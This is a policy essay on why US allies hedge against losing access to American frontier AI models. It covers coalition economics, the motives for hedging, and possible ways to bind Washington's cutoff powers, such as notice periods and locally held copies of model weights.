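In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, the economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained why countries with a common interest may still spend too little on it. Each ally weighs the cost of contributing against its own benefit and ignores the benefit to its partners. Suppose a €1 billion project would bring each of five allies €400 million in benefits. The group would receive €2 billion in benefits, but no ally would pay for the project alone.

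They also predicted that larger members would pay a disproportionate share of the cost. A large country values the common good enough to pay for much of it, which leaves its smaller partners little reason to add more. They found this pattern in NATO, where members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The United States paid the disproportionate share in NATO, but a coalition of middle powers has no comparable member. Germany and France have the largest economies in the EU, and neither has offered to pay most of the cost of a shared frontier model.

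The theory applies best to benefits that partners can enjoy without contributing, such as an open-weight model, which any country can download on the day of its release. Computing power is different because the owners of a supercomputer can refuse time to countries that have not joined. This may be one reason EuroHPC has made more progress than plans for a shared model. Brookings proposes a similar rule for its coalition, giving members access in return for contributions, but this would be hard to combine with publishing the model's weights.

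### Five states and an American offer

Washington can also break up a coalition by making one member a better offer. Suppose, using invented figures, that five states split the €10 billion cost of a project worth €3 billion to each. Each pays €2 billion, for a net gain of €1 billion.

Washington then offers one of them special access to American models, worth €1.5 billion, if it leaves the project. It accepts because the offer is worth more than the €1 billion it would gain by staying. The remaining four now pay €2.5 billion each.

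| Members | Cost to each | Value to each | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €2 billion | €3 billion | €1 billion |
| 4 | €2.5 billion | €3 billion | €0.5 billion |
| 3 | €3.33 billion | €3 billion | Loss of €0.33 billion |

Persuading the next member to leave is cheaper, because any offer worth more than €0.5 billion is now enough. The remaining three members would then lose money and should abandon the project. Washington would have ended a project worth €5 billion to its members by offering two of them a little over €2 billion in total.

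This result depends on several assumptions:

- The project costs €10 billion however many states take part, and they share the cost equally.
- A state that leaves gets nothing from the project and pays no penalty.
- The states have not yet spent the money. Once they have built a data centre, leaving saves them much less.
- A state cannot accept the American offer and stay in the project.
- The state trusts Washington to keep its promise.

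A coalition might survive if these assumptions changed. A penalty of more than €0.5 billion for leaving would make the original offer unattractive. The other four members could also pay the wavering state just over €0.5 billion to stay, about €125 million each, and still be better off than if it left. But every member would then have a reason to claim that it had an American offer too.

The offer's value also depends on trust. If the state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Washington will withdraw the access before it brings any benefit, the offer is worth less than €1 billion on average, and the state should stay in the coalition. The June shutdown therefore made American offers less effective at breaking up coalitions.

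### Have American offers been exclusive?

Little in the public record suggests that an ally must choose between working with the United States and working with other middle powers. The EU and Germany joined the US-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and still made new agreements with Canada, which was not a member. Britain signed the first Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, renewed its AI partnership with Canada, and then signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026.

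The conditions in the Diffusion Rule and the American AI Exports Program were mainly about keeping out Chinese suppliers, and neither prevented a country from joining an allied project.

A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported on 14 August, could change this. According to Brookings, it is addressed to the 35 countries that signed the June declaration on AI and growth. It would tell them they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation. Kazakhstan had joined it and also signed the Pax Silica declaration. But the draft did not name China, so Washington could apply the same words to a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

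An American offer can also weaken a shared project even if it is not exclusive. If reliable access to American models reduced the project's value to one state from €3 billion to €1.8 billion, that state would no longer want to pay €2 billion for it, even if Washington had not asked it to leave. This is probably the more common problem, since most allies can already buy very good American models for much less than it would cost to build their own.

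### China, national champions and unequal access

Allies also disagree about which risks they are preparing for. Some EU members consider China a greater threat than an American cutoff, while others want to protect their exports to China. A coalition would have to decide early whether it could use Chinese open-weight models or sell its own technology to Chinese customers. France opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, and Brookings treats that dispute as an example of European fragmentation.

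Governments also have their own companies to protect. France has Mistral, Canada and Germany now share an interest in Cohere, Japan supports Noetra, and South Korea runs a competition among domestic developers. A single shared model could take customers and public money from all these companies. EU members also compete to host data centres and gain the jobs, and any large new EU borrowing to pay for the centres would need unanimous agreement.

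The United States has given some allies more access than others, and allies with more access have less reason to pay for an alternative. Britain's AI Security Institute could test some American models before their release, while ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5. A British minister might reasonably fear losing that early access by joining a project that Washington disliked. Chatham House says the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American data-centre project Stargate, aligned itself with Washington from a position of strength. A middle power that can get similar terms on its own may prefer them to a share in a European data centre that will not open until 2028.

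## Why allies hedge: four explanations tested against the record

By late 2026, companies in allied countries were keeping backup AI models, and their governments were paying for chips, developers and joint projects. There are four common explanations for this hedging. Allies may fear that Washington will cut them off to force a concession. They may fear losing access by accident, or as a side effect of American domestic politics. They may be using these fears to justify industrial policy (support for their own companies) that they wanted anyway. Or they may hedge to gain bargaining power.

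One government can have all four motives at once, but each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Main motive | When hedging should grow | Who should hedge most | Effect of better access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of coercion | After American threats and sanctions | Countries in a dispute with Washington | Small while the dispute lasts |
| Fear of an accidental cutoff | After the June 2026 shutdown | Heavy users of hosted models, however friendly | Small unless it comes with notice or a fixed procedure |
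| Industrial policy | Whenever there is money for it | Countries with AI companies to support | None |
| Bargaining power | Before negotiations | Countries with something Washington needs | Hedging should fall |

### Trust fell before the shutdown

Most surveys on this subject cover Europe and ask about American technology in general, not frontier models. Some of the most useful come from Bitkom, a German digital industry association, because it repeats questions from year to year.

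In November 2025, Bitkom's *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* reported that German companies were losing trust in their foreign suppliers, above all the United States. According to Heise's *Digital Sovereignty*, 38 percent of companies still fully trusted the United States, down from 51 percent that January, and 49 percent feared losing access to software and platform services. Only 14 percent named restrictions on cloud services as a risk, so the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

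Bitkom surveyed 603 German companies for its *Cloud Report 2026*. The report came out on 17 June, five days after the June directive, so most of the companies had probably answered before the directive was issued. According to Reuters, 85 percent considered Germany too dependent on American cloud providers, up from 78 percent a year earlier. Almost two-thirds of cloud users felt that US policy was forcing them to rethink their plans, up from half.

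The public was worried too. In a survey presented to members of the European Parliament in March 2026, 86 percent of respondents thought the United States might suddenly restrict Europe's access to digital services, and 59 percent said this was already a real risk (BB.LV's *Can Trump Disconnect the Internet for Europe?* (2026)).

The June shutdown therefore cannot have started the loss of trust, although it may have made companies hurry. Fear of coercion fits the timing better. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* traces European talk of a "kill switch" to the pause in American intelligence and weapons for Ukraine and to the Trump administration's attacks on European technology rules. But the administration also imposed tariffs in the same months, and nearly every company in Bitkom's 2025 survey expected them to cost it money. Some of the lost trust may reflect anger about trade.

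Industrial policy has the longest history of the four explanations. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Europeans have wanted their own large cloud companies for a decade or more. Yet the Atlantic Council's *Digital Sovereignty* observed in February 2026 that most EU governments had hesitated until recently to discriminate against American suppliers. The old wish to help European companies cannot explain why reluctant governments changed their minds when they did. Fear of Washington probably gave supporters of an existing policy the majority they had lacked.

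### Who worries and who pays

Denmark, which President Trump had threatened over Greenland, is the strongest example for the coercion explanation. *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026) reports a Eurobarometer survey in which 76 percent of Danes, the largest share in the EU, said they would switch to a European digital provider even if it cost more. Swedes, whom Trump had also threatened with tariffs, came next at 73 percent. But the share was also 73 percent among Croatians, who had received no such threat.

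Estonians were the least willing, at 35 percent, followed by Bulgarians and Czechs at 45 percent. Johan Linåker, a Swedish researcher, told Trindade Pereira that people in some eastern countries see digital tools as a commodity and have other priorities. Security may be one of those priorities. Estonia borders Russia and relies on American protection, so it has more to lose than most countries if it angers the US government.

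Threats seem to affect what the public wants, but government spending seems to depend more on whether a country has its own AI industry. Denmark has set aside 80 million kroner (about €11 million) for 2026 to 2029 to reduce its dependence on large technology companies. France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which all have domestic developers to support, have announced far more for AI. Japan and South Korea did so while on good terms with Washington. This is only a rough pattern, because there are so few countries and Denmark is much smaller than the other four.

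Companies hedge less in what they buy than in what they say. Bitkom found that 71 percent of German companies using or considering cloud services bought them from American providers, although only 8 percent preferred to. Nearly 40 percent would accept some disadvantages to keep their data in Germany, up from 27 percent a year earlier. That is still less than half the share that complained of dependence.

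Governments also buy American technology. The Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, examined procurement records for national defence cloud services in 28 European countries (Desmarais (2026), in *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns*). The newspaper Dawn reported that the institute rated 16 of them at high risk from an American cutoff, including Germany, Poland and Britain, and only Austria as lower risk.

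Allies may hedge partly because people doubt that replacing American services would work. YouGov polled five large EU countries in March 2026 and found that about 60 percent of respondents liked the idea, but only 40 percent thought it realistic (Scott 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*). In Germany, 51 percent called it unrealistic.

Surveys also mix two worries that *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) separates. The kill switch is the American government's power to stop a service. The long arm is its power to make an American company hand over data stored abroad. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 41 percent of companies feared the long arm. A company that moves its files to a German provider for privacy may look as if it is hedging against a cutoff.

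### Does favoured access reduce hedging?

Britain has had better access to American models than the EU. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* attributes this to the close ties between Britain's AI Security Institute and Washington. Britain still put new money into domestic AI companies and hardware in 2026. Japan, a founder of Pax Silica, is one of the largest investors in the world.

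The United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, has the strongest American assurance of continued access to chips. Officials called it "ironclad", provided the country keeps to agreed security terms. The country also invests heavily in its own AI, although much of that money pays for projects with American companies.

These cases count against the bargaining explanation, under which countries should cut back once they get good terms. They fit the industrial policy explanation, but a government could also keep spending because it doubts that the good terms will last. Britain had reason to doubt this. According to Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica*, the United States reportedly halted work on a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025 to win concessions on unrelated trade matters.

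Favoured access may discourage joint projects more than it discourages hedging at home. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that Britain, Japan and South Korea would be unlikely to commit reliably to a coalition building its own frontier AI, because of their ties to Washington and their need for its military protection. This is one analyst's judgement, but it would explain why close allies hedge mainly at home.

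### Where only officials' statements exist

There is little evidence for the bargaining motive beyond what officials and commentators say. Roberto Viola asked Washington for guaranteed access on the EU's behalf and did not get it, which shows that the EU wanted a deal but not that it had built anything to obtain one. Reiners describes the EU and Canada as joining forces partly to strengthen their bargaining position. If bargaining were the main aim, a government might be expected to say what it would give up for a guarantee, such as a planned data centre. None appears to have done so publicly.

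The EU's industrial motive may be easier to test. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels of assurance and require public bodies to use higher levels for sensitive work. The top level would effectively exclude non-European companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim of the wider package was to ensure that nobody has a kill switch over Europe's critical systems. Under a test Chavez suggests, the levels would be industrial policy if American companies still could not qualify after Washington accepted binding limits on its power to cut services off. Washington has offered no such limits, so nobody can run the test yet.

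Governments' motives are hard to establish from outside. Historians know what British ministers said in secret when they decided in 1947 to build an atomic bomb, but no comparable record is public for the decisions of 2025 and 2026.

### Would a cutoff cost Washington too much?

The economics support Reiners's view that a deliberate cutoff would hurt the United States too much to be likely. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Willison (2026), points out that American companies are building data centres for a worldwide market, and that developers earn most from a model in the few months before competitors catch up. Europe is a large customer, so losing it would cost these companies substantial revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Washington Could Activate a Kill Switch to Terminate European Access* also describes a general cutoff as a remote possibility, and puts trade and investment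 between the United States and the EU at €1.6 trillion in 2023.

The argument is much weaker for small targets. When sanctions on Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, threatened his email account, Microsoft risked almost no revenue. The company told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected this inaccurate testimony, after reports that it had warned the court it would lose all service unless it cut him off.

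A threat to cut off access can have an effect without being carried out. In February 2026, the US Treasury proposed to exclude the Swiss bank MBaer from the American financial system. Swiss regulators had already revoked the bank's licence, and the bank was appealing. It dropped the appeal the next day and went into liquidation, so the Treasury never had to complete the measure. An allied hospital can reasonably expect Washington not to cut off all of Europe, but an official, company or agency in a dispute with Washington has less reason to be confident about its own access.

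The United States also issued the June directive despite high costs, taking a leading American product off the market. Reiners and Leicht agree that the directive was not aimed at allies, whom Leicht calls collateral damage. This supports the second explanation. It also makes Reiners's argument less reassuring, because officials who are not thinking about allies will not consider the consequences of losing them.

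### Is digital sovereignty a trap?

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, makes the American government's case against allies building their own AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and a national model. They would duplicate one another's work in markets too small to support it and end up with outdated technology. He prefers the American approach to 5G. The United States had no leading maker of radio equipment, so American companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run over it.

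Helberg is right that copying a whole AI industry forty times would be wasteful, as the cost of following the frontier shows. His 5G example is less convincing, because network equipment stays with the buyer and mostly keeps working if relations worsen, and no ally had just switched off American networks. Reiners objects that Helberg never addresses why Europeans want sovereignty. Most allies also aren't trying to copy everything. An open-weight model stored as a backup can keep a hospital's booking system running without being the best in the world.

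Leicht accepts much of Helberg's argument but worries about the consequences of self-sufficiency. *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes how protection spreads. A government requires public bodies to buy domestic AI, which is worse than the foreign alternatives. Companies that use it become less competitive, so they need protection too. The longer this goes on, the more painful it becomes to reopen the market.

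He also thinks half measures would fail. He roughly estimates that a coalition that wanted its own frontier model might need about 3 million advanced chips and $500 billion over four years. He argues that a cheaper developer some months behind would be no use if Washington locked down the frontier, and unnecessary if it did not. But this overlooks temporary cutoffs, the only kind that has happened so far. For 18 days in June, a slightly weaker model under European control would have been worth having, even though the frontier was not locked down before or afterwards.

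### Making each side need the other

Leicht favors integration. He argues that shared values have not protected alliances from changes in domestic politics, so allies should make themselves useful. They would supply the machines, materials and industrial data that American AI companies need, and get dependable access in return. Germany would be doing more of what it already does well, which voters will accept more easily than a gamble on a national AI model.

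Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, replies that the United States can revoke access to a model at once, but an ally cannot easily undo a supply-chain commitment. For example, a Korean company that builds a memory factory in Texas in return for access can't readily move the factory if that access ends. Leicht himself identifies a related weakness. The United States is trying to bring home the same industries it wants from its allies, so it may eventually stop needing their help.

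In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes a deal that partly answers the objection. Allies would offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres on allied soil in exchange for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. If the companies broke the contract, the ally could cut the power as quickly as the United States can withdraw a model, leaving them with an idle building. If Washington ordered the cutoff, the same companies would lobby against it.

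This is the most promising version of mutual dependence, because both sides could act equally quickly. However, an American order overrides a contract, so its success depends on lobbying by American companies. In June, pressure from those companies may have helped to end the shutdown, but did not prevent it. Cutting the power would also hurt any local hospital or bank that used the same data centre. Leicht concedes in *The Moonshot*, written just after the directive, that no interdependence truly binds an administration as volatile as this one.

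### What happened after Snowden

*The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the June shutdown with the events of 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked files about American surveillance. Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary that year. Early reports wrongly claimed that the agency was tapping directly into American internet companies' servers. President Obama then reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. In Kerry's view, the United States treated its allies as adversaries in both cases, and both led them to look for other suppliers.

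The Obama administration eventually declassified a large amount of material, appointed independent experts to review surveillance, and in 2014 gave foreigners some additional safeguards. Companies began publishing how many government requests they received. Even so, the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and it is now reviewing a third.

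Kerry shows convincingly that trust takes much longer to repair than to lose. But the consequences for American companies were less alarming than his comparison implies. Although distrust lasted after the 2013 surveillance disclosures, most customers stayed, and American companies still dominate Europe's cloud market. A cutoff may have stronger effects, because a customer under surveillance still has a working service. After 2013, European courts could also block data transfers until Washington offered better terms, but no European court can order an American company to switch a model back on.

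### Permanent power, temporary restraint

Reiners, Kerry and Chavez all want Washington to reassure its allies. This is difficult because of what economists call a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if its maker will later have a reason to break it and can do so without immediate penalty.

Suppose officials facing a security scare think a cutoff is worth $10 billion to the United States. It would cost American companies $30 billion in lost contracts, spread evenly over ten years, so the country as a whole would lose. But officials who expect to leave in two years may count only the first $6 billion, and they will order the cutoff. An ally can foresee this when the United States promises it access, so it pays for a backup anyway. To be credible, the promise would have to add more than $4 billion to the cost in those first two years, or take the decision away from those officials.

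Chavez calls the legal side of this "permanent power, temporary restraint". Congress wrote the power to cut off allies into export control and sanctions laws that only Congress can repeal. A promise to use that power sparingly usually rests on an executive order or a policy, which the next president can cancel in a day. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

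Public promises still have some value. Officials know that breaking the "ironclad" promise to the Emirates without a good reason would make other buyers doubt American assurances, but the damage would come later and fall mostly on other people.

The United States once made a technology promise hard to break. In 2007, seven years after it stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade it. A later president who wanted to degrade the signal in the same way would need new satellites.

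### What would bind Washington

Rasser proposes the most ambitious remedy, a law creating an agency to review the security of frontier models. The agency would have emergency powers suited to AI and a choice of measures short of a shutdown, and eventually the United States and its allies would accept each other's reviews. A law would bind officials because they could not cancel it themselves and a court could enforce it. Allies would need a right to bring cases, and judges would have to act within days, since the lawsuit over the June directive ended when access returned. A president might weaken the agency by replacing the people who run it. Chavez cites a recent Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, as a warning that a statute must protect the reviewers as well as the rules. Congress would first have to pass the law, and Leicht describes Congress as frozen on AI.

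Licence exemptions for allies would be much quicker, because the Commerce Department could issue them alone. It could also withdraw them without anyone else's approval, and Chavez notes that existing rules already let it revoke a licence without notice. An exemption would also need to cover letters to a single company, like the one used in June. Otherwise, a letter to Anthropic could make a general exemption for Germany useless without revoking it. Writing the exemption into a law or treaty, with a fixed period before it could end, would make it far stronger.

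A notice period would constrain Washington less than a broader guarantee, so it may be easier to obtain. Under Chavez's proposal, the government would have to say which legal power it is using, warn the ally and give it a chance to fix the problem. Where possible, the government would slow a service or hand it over under supervision before stopping it, and essential services such as healthcare would keep running. Thirty days' notice would give a hospital time to prepare a backup. As with a broader guarantee, the main weakness is the emergency exception, which officials would have used in June. The rule would be more useful if it defined an emergency narrowly and required the government to justify its decision soon afterwards. A breach of the notice rule would at least be obvious at once, whereas a breach of a vague promise of reliable access could be disputed.

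The remaining remedy is to keep a copy on allied soil, which comes closest to the GPS precedent because it removes part of the power to cut off service. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop serving them. Google offers a cloud that customers can run with no outside connection. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be a copy of its weights in a data centre run by an allied company. A letter from Washington could make continued use illegal under American law, but it could not shut the model down. The ally's government could order the local company to keep running it, as Britain ordered John Brown to deliver its turbines in 1982.

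Developers have strong reasons to refuse. If a copy were stolen, the thief would have their most valuable product, and in June they could not have withdrawn a dangerous model from a site they did not control. Washington could also forbid the transfer. An older model would be easier to agree on because it is less dangerous and less valuable to a thief. But it would fall further behind unless the developer kept replacing it, and the first American order would stop those replacements.
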